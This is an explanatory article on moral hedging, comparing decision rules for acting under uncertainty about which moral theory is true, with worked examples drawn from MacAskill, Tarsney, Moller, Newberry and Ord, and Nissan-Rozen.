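# Moral hedging: choosing actions acceptable across several moral theories

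## What moral hedging is and the case for it

Moral hedging is a way of deciding what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is true. Someone who hedges gives weight to what other plausible theories imply, as well as the one they find most likely, and above all avoids acts that would be gravely wrong if one of those theories were true. The idea belongs to moral philosophy and decision theory. It has reached a wider public through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

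*Moral uncertainty*, an article from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a diner who can order either foie gras or vegetarian risotto and would enjoy both equally. The diner thinks there is a 55% chance that animal welfare does not matter morally. If it does matter, eating the foie gras would be deeply wrong; otherwise, the two dishes are equally good choices. The risotto therefore seems clearly better, because the diner gives up nothing by ordering it and avoids a 45% chance of doing something deeply wrong.

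The diner's doubt is an example of moral uncertainty, which means doubt about which moral claims or theories are true. Doubt about whether force-feeding hurts a goose is factual, but someone who knows exactly how much it hurts can still wonder whether that matters. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the case of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all of this and still not know whether she has a duty to give the money away.

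A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The diner, for example, has a credence of 0.45 in the view that animal welfare matters. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are, according to a given moral theory. Hedging contrasts with a rule called My Favourite Theory, under which one follows only the theory in which one has the most credence. Edward Gracely proposed this rule in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on the subject.

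### Two rules under one name

In the academic literature, to hedge is to consider both one's credence in each moral theory and what is at stake according to that theory when choosing how to act. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives an example that involves no grave wrong. Someone has a credence of 0.8 that they have a weak obligation to keep a promise by donating to a school reunion fund, and a credence of 0.2 that they have a much stronger obligation to give the same money to the charity GiveDirectly. A hedger may conclude that the money should go to GiveDirectly, because the less likely obligation is so much stronger.

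The strict form of this idea is maximizing expected choiceworthiness. For each option one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to Tᵢ. The sum covers every theory in which one has any credence, and one should choose the option with the highest total. The sum makes sense only if choiceworthiness has a common unit across the theories, and philosophers disagree about whether it ever does.

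The popular rule is simpler. 80,000 Hours recommends "moral caution", which means that if an action is extremely wrong on one plausible view, one should probably not take it, even if other views permit or favour it. For example, it advises people who care mainly about consequences to avoid serious violations of rights. This can be stated as the acceptability rule, under which one should choose an option that is not gravely wrong on any theory one takes seriously. The rule involves no multiplication, but it needs cut-offs for how much credence makes a theory serious and how bad a wrong must be to count as grave.

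80,000 Hours says that doing what seems best on balance across several views is likely to lead to moral caution. It often does, but not always. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in theory T1 and 0.4 in theory T2, and that any score below −10 counts as a grave wrong.

| Option | Score on T1 (credence 0.6) | Score on T2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | −20 | 10 |
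| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X, if it is worse on T2 | 30 | −50 | −2 |

In the first two rows, a follower of My Favourite Theory picks X because it does better on T1. Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness also picks X, since its expectation is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 and Y's is 4. The acceptability rule requires Y, because X's score of −20 on T2 is below the cut-off. If X scores −50 on T2 instead, its expectation falls to −2 and both hedging rules select Y, while My Favourite Theory still selects X.

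X and Y have equal expectations when X scores −35 on T2. So for any score between −10 and −35, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means choosing X and accepting a 40% risk of a grave wrong for a large gain if T1 is true. The rules also respond differently to credence. With a credence of only 0.05 in T2, even the worse version of X has an expectation of 26, but the acceptability rule still excludes it unless 0.05 is too little for T2 to count as a serious theory. The acceptability rule is therefore a separate and usually more cautious policy, and an argument for one rule need not support the other.

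### From Catholic theology to decision theory

From the sixteenth century onwards, Catholic theologians debated a version of this problem, namely how confident one must be that an act is permissible before doing it. In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina held that one may follow a "probable" opinion, such as one backed by a recognized authority, even when the opposite opinion is more probable. Many Jesuits defended this doctrine, called probabilism. Its strictest opponents held that when in doubt one must take the morally safer side. Tarsney describes the dispute as between the easier-going Jesuits and the Jansenists, a rigorist party that included Blaise Pascal and demanded near-certainty before anyone took a moral risk. Immanuel Kant later sided with the rigorists, writing that one ought to "hazard nothing that may be wrong". The acceptability rule resembles that position but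 is milder, because it concerns only grave wrongs and only theories that one takes seriously.

Tarsney traces the recent philosophical interest in moral uncertainty to Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), which applied expected-value reasoning to doubts about morality as well as doubts about facts. His method for comparing stakes across theories met powerful criticism, much of it from Andrew Sepielli, and according to Tarsney nobody has defended it since. Sepielli's *What to do when you don't know what to do* (2009) also uses expected value but proposes a different method for comparing differences in value across rival moral views. The field was still small in 2020, when MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord described their book as only the second modern one on the topic.

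### What is wrong with following the likeliest theory

The restaurant example counts against the simplest form of My Favourite Theory, but not every form. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended a version on which one turns to one's second-favourite theory whenever the favourite permits every option, and that version also favours the risotto. The diner can prefer the risotto without weighing the theories against each other, because it is better on one and no worse on the other. A defender of hedging therefore needs cases in which the theories favour different options.

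MacAskill and colleagues give this example. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets all of the drug, she survives with half the welfare of a healthy life, which they score as 50. If Charlotte gets all of it, she recovers completely, which they score as 100. If Susan splits it, both survive at 49. Susan is certain that welfare simply adds up, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's.

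Treating Anne, splitting the drug and treating Charlotte score 50, 49 and 0 if only Anne counts, and 50, 98 and 100 if both count equally. Splitting the drug has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5, compared with 50 for each of the other options. It is also slightly wrong on both views, so Susan can be certain that it is not the best thing to do. No one who followed a single theory, or who chose the option most likely to be right, would split the drug. Yet it seems the only responsible choice. Both hedging rules favour it if, as MacAskill and colleagues suppose, giving everything to Anne is a grave wrong on the view that chimpanzees matter equally.

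They also object that My Favourite Theory's verdicts depend on how one counts theories. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it, so My Favourite Theory favours killing. Then she learns that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and she gives 0.3 to each. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so the verdict reverses, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed.

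Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they differ. This removes the arbitrariness but has an implausible consequence. Someone might have a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and spread the remaining 0.98 evenly over 98 variants of a rival theory, which differ from one another only in rare cases. Utilitarianism would then be their favourite theory, and they would have to follow it even where all 98 variants agree against it. This is a serious objection to My Favourite Theory, but it does not by itself show that stakes matter, since one could avoid it by choosing whichever option is most likely to be right. The case of Susan counts against that alternative.

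### The analogy with factual risk

The most common positive argument starts from a case of ordinary risk. Julia is late for work and could speed round a blind corner. She thinks that probably no one is crossing the road there, but if someone is, she will injure them severely. If she slows down, she will arrive a few minutes later. Nearly everyone agrees that she should slow down, even though speeding would probably do no harm.

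Harry is choosing dinner and would enjoy meat more than the vegetarian dish. He thinks it unlikely that animals matter morally, but if they do, eating meat is seriously wrong. Like Julia, he must weigh a small, certain loss against an unlikely but serious wrong. If Julia should slow down, it seems that Harry should order the vegetarian dish. MacAskill and colleagues find this kind of argument in earlier writing on vegetarianism and abortion. They accept the analogy but warn that practical conclusions do not follow as directly as those writers assumed.

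One possible difference between moral and factual doubt is that basic moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that one of them holds. MacAskill and colleagues answer with an example from mathematics. The thousandth decimal digit of π either is or is not a 7, and necessarily so. Someone who has not worked it out should still have a credence of 0.1 that it is, and should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

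They add a case in which a person cannot tell whether their doubt is factual or moral. Someone is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. They may not know what chickens can experience, or they may not know what makes a being a person in the morally relevant sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, it could be very important to find out which kind it was before eating the chicken, which seems absurd. Philosophers who hold that moral doubt has no bearing on what one should do would have to accept this conclusion or find a difference that the example misses.

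The analogy's implications depend on how one ought to handle factual risk. MacAskill and colleagues take expected utility theory as the standard account, in which one weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest average. Applied to moral doubt, this is maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They also allow that if one should give extra weight to bad outcomes when facing factual risk, one should do the same when facing moral risk.

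The analogy with factual risk gives less support to the acceptability rule. Julia's choice fits the rule, but few people apply such a rule to factual risks generally. Even careful driving carries some chance of killing someone, and most people accept that chance to run ordinary errands. Tarsney notes, however, that someone might handle factual doubts about breaking a moral constraint by setting a threshold, ruling out an act once the probability of a violation is high enough, and that such a threshold seems to carry over naturally to moral doubt. The analogy therefore supports something like the acceptability rule for people who already think this way, and expected choiceworthiness for everyone else.

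### Acting on one's own moral beliefs

Tarsney also argues from the nature of rationality. According to the enkratic principle, rationality requires people to choose what they justifiably believe they ought to do. On this view, someone who judges an act to be right but feels no pull towards it is incoherent.

The main rival is the Humean conception, on which rationality is a matter of satisfying one's desires. Tarsney compares the two using the example of Simon, a would-be ascetic who believes that fasting in the desert is the most worthwhile thing he could do, but that endless partying would best satisfy his desires. Tarsney thinks it more coherent for Simon to fast, because he could justify the fasting to himself but not the partying. A convinced Humean will disagree, but Tarsney points out that moral beliefs nearly always bring some motivation, so even a Humean should grant that these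 beliefs usually give a person some reason to act.

This modest result makes moral beliefs relevant to rational choice but leaves open how to treat partial beliefs. To include them, Tarsney returns to the parallel with factual risk and imagines a newly elected World Dictator for Life whose credence is evenly split between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values only human excellence. One social plan would give each citizen 100 units of excellence and no pleasure, another 100 units of pleasure and no excellence, and a third 95 units of each. Tarsney thinks nearly anyone in the dictator's place would choose the third plan and would regard the choice as based on reasons rather than taste. Such a person already treats degrees of moral belief as relevant to rational choice. Besides, an instruction to choose whichever plan is in fact best would be useless to the dictator, who has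 no reliable way to follow it.

Even so, Tarsney says that this does not yet amount to hedging. One could grant that a stronger moral belief gives a stronger reason and still ignore the stakes by choosing whatever is most likely to be right. Ralph Wedgwood's version of the enkratic principle rules this out. Wedgwood imagines someone who is 99.9% confident that an act will save one life and do nothing else, but who sees a 0.1% risk that it will destroy a city and kill a million people. This person believes, in the everyday sense, that the act would be for the best. Going ahead would still be madness, since the expected loss is a thousand lives. Wedgwood therefore restates the principle to say that rationality requires one to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Anyone who accepts this restatement, and counts moral doubts alongside factual ones, has arrived at the academic rule. Tarsney rests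 the argument on a weaker version, which more people can accept but which proves less. Neither version particularly supports the acceptability rule, because neither treats grave wrongs as a special category.

### Moral caution as a moral duty

The best support for the acceptability rule comes from a principle that Jonathan Matheson proposed in 2016 and that *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* explains and defends. It applies to people who have considered whether an act is wrong in their circumstances. Doing the act is morally wrong if they know that refraining from it is not morally wrong and if, given what it is reasonable to believe, they should either believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or suspend judgement on whether it is. An incautious person therefore does wrong on Matheson's principle, whereas the arguments from rationality imply that such a person is irrational.

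In the central case, Vlad is operating a car crusher at a junkyard. A friend screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car. Another friend says he has not seen the girl but is quite sure she is not in there. Vlad should suspend judgement about whether she is, and he knows there is nothing wrong with waiting. So it would be wrong for him to crush the car before finding out, even if it is empty.

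Vlad's doubt is about a fact. The paper adds the case of Trina to show that purely moral doubt works the same way. Trina's employer reimburses her travel, and an airline has refunded her fare as compensation for a miserable trip. She wonders whether she may still submit the original receipt. She and a friend agree on all the facts but disagree about whether submitting it would be permissible. If Trina should suspend judgement on whether submitting it would be a serious wrong, and knows that she may choose not to, then she should not submit it. The verdict is plausible, but the case is weaker than Vlad's because many readers will think it wrong to claim the money anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much the verdict depends on the risk.

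The principle covers more everyday choices than one might expect when it is combined with the claim that people should suspend judgement on a question if they know the relevant experts are widely split on it. For example, moral philosophers are widely split on whether eating meat is seriously wrong, but hardly any think it wrong to abstain.

The principle is narrow in other respects. The paper contrasts it with a more demanding rule, like the one Lockhart defended, under which one may never choose an act when some alternative is more likely to be right. That rule excludes an act that is 89% likely to be permissible if another is 93% likely to be, whereas Matheson's principle does not, because a person who is 89% confident that an act is permissible has no reason to suspend judgement. For the same reason, the principle forbids the diner, whose credences are 55% and 45%, from eating the foie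 gras, but does not apply to Harry, who thinks it unlikely that animals matter. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can still require Harry to abstain if the possible wrong is grave enough, so it can be stricter than Matheson's principle at low credences.

Matheson's principle also doesn't cover every case that the acceptability rule does. It requires an alternative that one knows is not wrong, while the acceptability rule requires only one that is not gravely wrong. Susan has no alternative that meets the stricter requirement, since splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both of her views. The principle therefore supports the acceptability rule in cases like the restaurant, where one option is clearly not wrong, but does not apply to cases like Susan's.

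The principle also has a troubling implication. Imagine a society whose best-placed moral thinkers are divided over whether interracial marriage is a serious wrong. Remaining single is clearly permissible, so the principle seems to forbid a couple in that society to marry. The paper offers two replies. One is to accept the verdict as a harm that a bad intellectual environment does to the people in it. The other is to weaken the principle by adding to its second condition, so that refraining must be free of wrong and also involve no significant moral loss for the agent. Giving up such a marriage is a significant loss on any sensible reading, so the weaker principle leaves the couple free to marry. But applying it requires asking how much a person loses by playing safe. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness always involves that question, and the acceptability rule was meant to avoid it.

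## Which options are safe on every moral view

Moral hedging is clearest when one option is much safer than the rest on every view a person takes seriously. Writers who first applied it to everyday decisions thought such options were common. An early example is *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, a 2012 post by the philosopher William MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded.

The post makes the same argument about killing animals for food, having an abortion for reasons of convenience, and buying luxuries instead of giving the money to fight extreme poverty. In each case, someone might think the act is probably permissible but shouldn't be certain. If killing animals or having an abortion is wrong, MacAskill reasons, it is roughly as wrong as murder. If buying luxuries is wrong, it is about as bad as walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. None of these acts has a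 moral benefit big enough to justify the risk, so MacAskill calls all three "morally reckless" and concludes that one ought not to do them.

### Caution and high stakes in effective altruism

In more recent advice, 80,000 Hours treats moral uncertainty as a reason to be very cautious about acts that seem clearly wrong by common sense, such as harming some people for the greater good. It also treats moral uncertainty as a reason to be more confident in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Longtermism draws support from the total view in population ethics, which holds that adding happy people to the world is good. The future could contain a vast number of people, so 80,000 Hours argues that anyone who gives the total view some weight should act as if longtermism were correct.

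The advice about common sense is cautious, but the argument for longtermism lets a theory with high stakes outweigh the others. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in the total view. On that view, a project to prevent human extinction scores 1,000, while on the other views it scores 0. A project to help people alive today scores 10 on every view. The extinction project has an expected choiceworthiness of 100 and the other project 10, so the total view determines the choice even though this person thinks it is 90% likely to be false. The acceptability rule excludes neither project, because neither is gravely wrong on any of the views.

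The two pieces of advice can also conflict. If the extinction project violated someone's rights, and its score on the other views fell to −50 as a result, its expected score would still be 55. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would then favour the violation that 80,000 Hours warns against.

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo argues that any being that can be harmed or benefited has moral standing. It is often unclear which beings qualify, so Sebo recommends erring on the side of including them, and extends this reasoning to octopuses, insects and possible artificial minds. Much of this doubt is about facts, although the standard for moral standing is itself open to dispute. Including more beings makes safe options harder to find. If insects may count, for instance, even a vegetarian meal carries some moral risk when the farmer has sprayed the crops with pesticide.

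### The case for one-sided risk

In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), Alexander Guerrero imagines Douglas, who is thinking of killing a healthy pig for dinner because he likes the taste. Douglas has tried hard to find out whether pigs have the kind of moral status that would make this wrong, and he still doesn't know. He has other food that he would enjoy and knows is permissible. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame if he kills the pig anyway, even if pigs turn out not to matter morally, because he knowingly took the risk without a compelling reason. Guerrero does not derive this from the rule of maximizing expected moral value, which he is wary of partly because of what it seems to imply about abortion.

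Ted Lockhart accepted the implication in his 2000 book, concluding that not having an abortion is the reasonable choice in the vast majority of cases and that philosophers' debate about abortion is therefore largely unnecessary for practical purposes. In a review of the book, Brian Weatherson suggested that such striking conclusions might count against the principle behind them.

In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) takes the more moderate position that moral risk gives a person a reason to refrain, but that other reasons can outweigh it. Moller imagines Frank, the dean of a medical school, who must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee approve of plan B. Six also approve of plan A, but the other four think it would be a moral catastrophe. If Frank chooses plan A because it would save him a little paperwork, he seems not to care enough about the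 risk of doing something terrible. But nobody has to ruin their life to avoid a tiny chance of a trivial wrong.

The strength of the reason to refrain depends on how likely and how serious the wrong is, and on how much the person would have to give up. It also depends on whether the person is responsible for facing the choice, and on whether refraining carries moral risks of its own. Moller thinks the risks on each side are roughly balanced for euthanasia, capital punishment and income redistribution. But for vegetarianism, "all of the risks fall on the one side", because no view seems to forbid avoiding meat.

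Moller thinks the moral risk in abortion decisions is usually one-sided too. One argument against abortion is that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and a fetus has such a future. Rejecting this argument means taking a position on difficult questions, such as whether an adult is the same being as the fetus they developed from. Few people think abortion is generally required, since that would make it generally wrong to give birth. Moller infers that most people have a moral reason to avoid abortion, and probably not a weak one, but does not extend this to the law. A legislator who bans abortion imposes heavy burdens on other people, which would be a serious wrong if abortion is permissible.

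### Risks on the other side

In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) argued that philosophers had drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically, partly because they had considered each issue separately. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter should also be unsure about population ethics and duties to the poor, and these doubts affect what they should eat.

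MacAskill and colleagues develop the argument in their 2020 book. A shopper who buys meat does not kill an animal but increases demand, which leads farmers to raise and kill more animals. Some farm animals, perhaps including cows and sheep, seem to have moderately happy lives. On the total view, creating such animals is good, so it may be wrong not to buy their meat. On critical-level views, a new life is good only if its welfare is above some positive threshold. Someone torn between these views should use an intermediate threshold, and might reasonably judge that a well-kept cow's life is above it. They might also reject the total view and think it wrong to be complicit in killing, and then vegetarianism could still be the better choice.

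The second complication is that money spent on a vegetarian diet could be donated instead. MacAskill and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that donating about $3,200 does as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would use up that much over forty years. The relevant comparison is with eating whatever is cheapest and donating the difference, even though a vegetarian diet may well be cheaper than a typical diet with meat.

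| If the truth is that... | Eating meat is | Eating vegetarian is | Eating whatever is cheapest and donating is |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals matter and one must donate | a significant wrong | a mild wrong | permissible |
| animals matter but one need not donate | a significant wrong | permissible | a moderate wrong |
| animals don't matter but one must donate | a significant wrong | a significant wrong | permissible |
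| animals don't matter and one need not donate | permissible | a mild personal cost | a mild personal cost |

Every option is wrong to some degree in at least one row of the table. The acceptability rule would select the cheapest diet if only significant wrongs count as grave, but would exclude all three options if moderate wrongs count too. The table also leaves out a natural compromise, eating cheap vegetarian food and donating the money left over.

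Having an abortion and continuing the pregnancy both carry moral risks. People who think the world is overpopulated, or who worry about the harm an extra person does to the environment or to animals, have a moral reason not to have another child. On a critical-level view with a high threshold, having a child could be wrong even if the child would be fairly happy. Anti-natalists think that having children is almost always wrong. Pregnancy also takes time and money that could help the poor. But Moller pointed out that these considerations balance the risk of abortion only if they make having a child about as wrong as killing an innocent person. Few people find such strong views plausible, so the risks may still be very unequal.

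MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral doubt alone cannot establish that people should avoid eating meat or having abortions, because the result depends on how likely each moral view is and how much is at stake according to it. They do not claim that the arguments against either practice fail, and they think the argument is "basically right" about factory-farmed chicken, because most people would agree that it is bad to create animals with such miserable lives. This still assumes that the chickens' lives are probably not worth living.

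### Two ways to make animals equal

Someone who knows how likely they think each moral theory is must still decide how to compare the stakes across theories. MacAskill and colleagues return to Harry, who thinks it unlikely that animals matter and must choose between chicken and a vegetarian meal. They suppose that ordinary morality gives human welfare 10,000 times the weight of animal welfare. The chicken gives Harry 0.01 units of benefit and does 1 unit of harm to animals, so it scores 0.01 × 10,000 − 1 = 99. The vegetarian meal gives him 0.001 units of benefit and does no harm, so it scores 10.

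Harry also has some credence in the view that humans and animals matter equally. You can get from ordinary morality to this view by raising the weight of animals to 10,000 or by lowering the weight of humans to 1.

| Option | Ordinary morality | Equality by raising animals | Equality by lowering humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian meal | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

The scores in the "raising animals" column are exactly 10,000 times those in the "lowering humans" column. The meals therefore compare with each other in the same way under both versions, which differ only in how much weight they carry relative to ordinary morality.

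Let p be Harry's credence in equality, with the rest of his credence in ordinary morality. If equality raises animals, the vegetarian meal has the higher expected choiceworthiness when:

10 > 99(1 − p) − 9,900p, which gives p > 89/9,999, or about 0.9%

If equality lowers humans, the condition becomes:

10(1 − p) + 0.001p > 99(1 − p) − 0.99p, which gives p > 89/89.991, or about 98.9%

These thresholds follow from inputs that MacAskill and colleagues chose for simplicity, so they are not estimates of how confident a real person would need to be. But Harry's choice depends heavily on the comparison. With a credence of 5% in equality, he should eat the vegetarian meal if equality raises the value of animals, and the chicken if it lowers the value of humans.

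Harry could divide his credence between the two versions. If he gives each 5%, the version that raises animals' moral value determines the result, and he should eat the vegetarian meal. If he gives that version only 0.1% and the other 9.9%, he should eat the chicken. MacAskill and colleagues see some merit in basing the choice on the higher-stakes version, but worry about doing so when its probability is very low.

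The acceptability rule has a related problem. Each version of equality, judged by its own standards, makes eating chicken a serious wrong, since the harm to animals is a hundred times Harry's benefit. But on the common scale, the version that lowers humans makes the wrong no larger than it is on ordinary morality. Anyone using the rule must decide which standard determines whether a wrong is serious.

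### When no option is safe

If every option is gravely wrong according to at least one theory that a person takes seriously, the acceptability rule cannot guide the choice. The person could require a higher credence before counting a theory as serious, but this may not remove all the conflicts. They could also compare how likely and how grave the possible wrongs are, which returns them to something like maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

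That rule can give an answer when every option is risky, but it is vulnerable to fanaticism, in which a very unlikely theory determines the choice because the stakes are so high under it. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot with time to search only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. Under a utilitarian theory, which has a credence of 0.99, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a theory with a very strong duty to save the person in evident danger, which has a credence of 0.01, the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot searches the right room even though the theory that favors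 it has a credence of only 1%.

The problem is worse when the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely wrong on the absolutist theory, its expected choiceworthiness is negative infinity, even if Doug's credence in that theory is only one in a billion. But Doug should presumably also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. In real life, every option has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so the options' expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule cannot be used to choose between them.

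Doug could avoid this by giving no credence to absolutism, but MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, because philosophers such as Kant seem to have held such views. Their main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. For instance, there is a tiny chance that going to church is the only way into an infinitely good heaven. They expect the best solution for factual risk to work for moral risk too, but admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. This is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of risk alike, but it does not help Doug decide what to do.

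Szabo and colleagues propose combining the scores differently, either by ranking options by their median score, weighted by credence, or by averaging the scores after trimming the most extreme ones. They prove that the median method is not fanatical at all. But when there are only two theories, the median is the score on the more likely one. The diner with a credence of 55% that animals don't matter would therefore again be indifferent between foie gras and risotto, which hedging was meant to avoid. The trimmed average is a compromise, since it can ignore a theory with a credence of 1% while still counting one with 45%, but someone has to choose how much to trim.

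### A parliament of moral theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006, an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. They bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. But the option with the most votes actually wins, because a real lottery could select something that almost every delegate opposes.

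Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count vertebrates, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who object only to pork. Pork pie is the best option under her favourite theory. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, with a combined credence of 50%, compared with 30% for the curry. But they think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate objects to it strongly.

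A moral parliament doesn't require anyone to compare the stakes on different theories. It also limits fanaticism, because higher stakes don't give a theory more delegates. And it can select compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness would reject. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, B scores 1 and 10, and C scores 5 on both. Whatever one's credences in the two theories, either A or B has an expected score of at least 5.5, so maximizing never selects C. A parliament could choose C because it is acceptable to both sides. People who value compromise for its own sake will see this as an advantage, while others will think C is simply a worse bet.

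The parliament's preferences can also be circular. If three equally likely theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Considering all of a person's future decisions together would solve this, but nobody could do so in practice. Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that there is no agreed set of rules for the parliament. Someone using the method has to guess how imaginary delegates would bargain, and may guess in favour of the answer they already prefer.

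### Doing good within probable moral limits

MacAskill and colleagues still expect moral uncertainty to change what people should do, but only after ethicists have worked out how plausible the competing views are and how their stakes compare. They use an example to show why this research could be valuable. A foundation leader has $10 million to spend on malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or on campaigns that would get 380 million hens out of cages. The leader is 99% sure that helping the hens has no value and gives 1% credence to the view that each hen helped is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns are therefore worth 38,000 healthy years in expectation, so the nets are the better choice.

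But there is a 1% chance that learning the truth would show that the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years, 3.7 million more than the nets. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years in expectation, which would cost $3.7 million to gain through nets. Real moral research rarely provides certainty, so this is an upper limit on what the leader should pay for it.

In the meantime, 80,000 Hours offers workable advice. It warns against violating rights and encourages people who don't judge acts only by their consequences to put more effort into doing enormous amounts of good. Together, these amount to a policy of doing good within probable moral limits. This policy holds up better than the original arguments about meat and abortion, because many plausible theories condemn serious violations of rights and few require them in ordinary life. It is less secure when the stakes are vast. Someone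 who wants the limits to hold even then cannot rely on maximizing expected choiceworthiness alone and needs something closer to the acceptability rule.

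## Nissan-Rozen's argument and the comparison of moral theories

In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) argues against hedging using a case in which every moral theory a person takes seriously ranks one option above another. Both hedging rules look safest in such cases because there seems to be no moral disagreement to hedge against. He rejects the claim that a choice must take into account degrees of moral value, not only credences. His argument therefore applies to maximizing expected choiceworthiness and a wider family of rules that weigh stakes, but not to My Favourite Theory.

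In the example, Bob has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. He can give money to charity C or enter a lottery with two outcomes that he thinks are equally likely: the money goes to charity A in one state of the world and to charity B in the other. T1 is risk-averse, and under it a gamble that gives the money to A with probability p, and to B otherwise, is worth p². T2 is risk-neutral, so under it a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes.

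| Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B for certain | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C for certain | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| The lottery | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

C scores higher than the lottery on both T1 (0.3 to 0.25) and T2 (0.6 to 0.5). Moral dominance is the principle that one should prefer x to y if every theory one gives credence to ranks x above y. Under this principle, Bob should choose C.

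Suppose the coin has landed heads, so the lottery would give the money to A. A averages 0.5 across the two theories and C averages 0.45, so a hedger would prefer the lottery. The same is true if the coin has landed tails, because the lottery then gives the money to B, which also averages 0.5. State dominance is the principle that if one would prefer x to y however the facts turn out, one should prefer x. By this principle, Bob should choose the lottery, so he cannot satisfy both principles.

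The conflict arises because T1 is risk-averse. If T1 were risk-neutral, the lottery would be worth 0.5 on T1, above C's 0.3. The theories would then disagree, and moral dominance would not apply. No choice of numbers can recreate the conflict when every theory is risk-neutral. An option that is better in every state is also better on average over the states, and with risk-neutral theories it doesn't matter whether one averages over states or theories first. So that option could not be worse on every theory.

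### Whose attitude to risk?

Nissan-Rozen distinguishes T1's attitude to risk from Bob's own. T1's attitude is part of the theory, since it determines how good it is, according to T1, to give A a 50% chance of the money. Bob's attitude concerns the gamble he takes by acting when he doesn't know which theory is true. He could be very cautious about moral error while giving credence to theories that are neutral about risks to charities. If Bob's attitude determined the lottery's value under T1, that value would no longer follow from T1 itself.

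A hedger might object that the table uses the wrong scale for T1. The economist John Harsanyi held that we measure value by choices between gambles. On T1, C is as good as a 54.8% chance of A, because 0.548² is 0.3, so on Harsanyi's view C should score 0.548 on T1. C then averages 0.574 across the two theories, which beats both A and B, so Bob should choose it however the coin lands.

The figure of 0.548 mixes how good C is with T1's risk aversion, and it is hard to see why that mixture should measure what is at stake on T1 compared with T2. But if the hedger separates the two, the original scores return, and so does the conflict. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, side with Harsanyi's critic Amartya Sen. They argue that Harsanyi's scale is only one of infinitely many ways to put numbers on the same ranking, and would match true value only by luck.

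### What Bob could give up

Bob has three options. He can reject moral dominance and take the lottery although both theories rank it lower. He can reject state dominance. Or he can deny that averaging T1's scores with T2's is meaningful, in which case nothing favours the lottery once the coin has landed. Nissan-Rozen rejects the averaging, and concludes that hedging rests on the false assumption that intertheoretic comparisons are meaningful.

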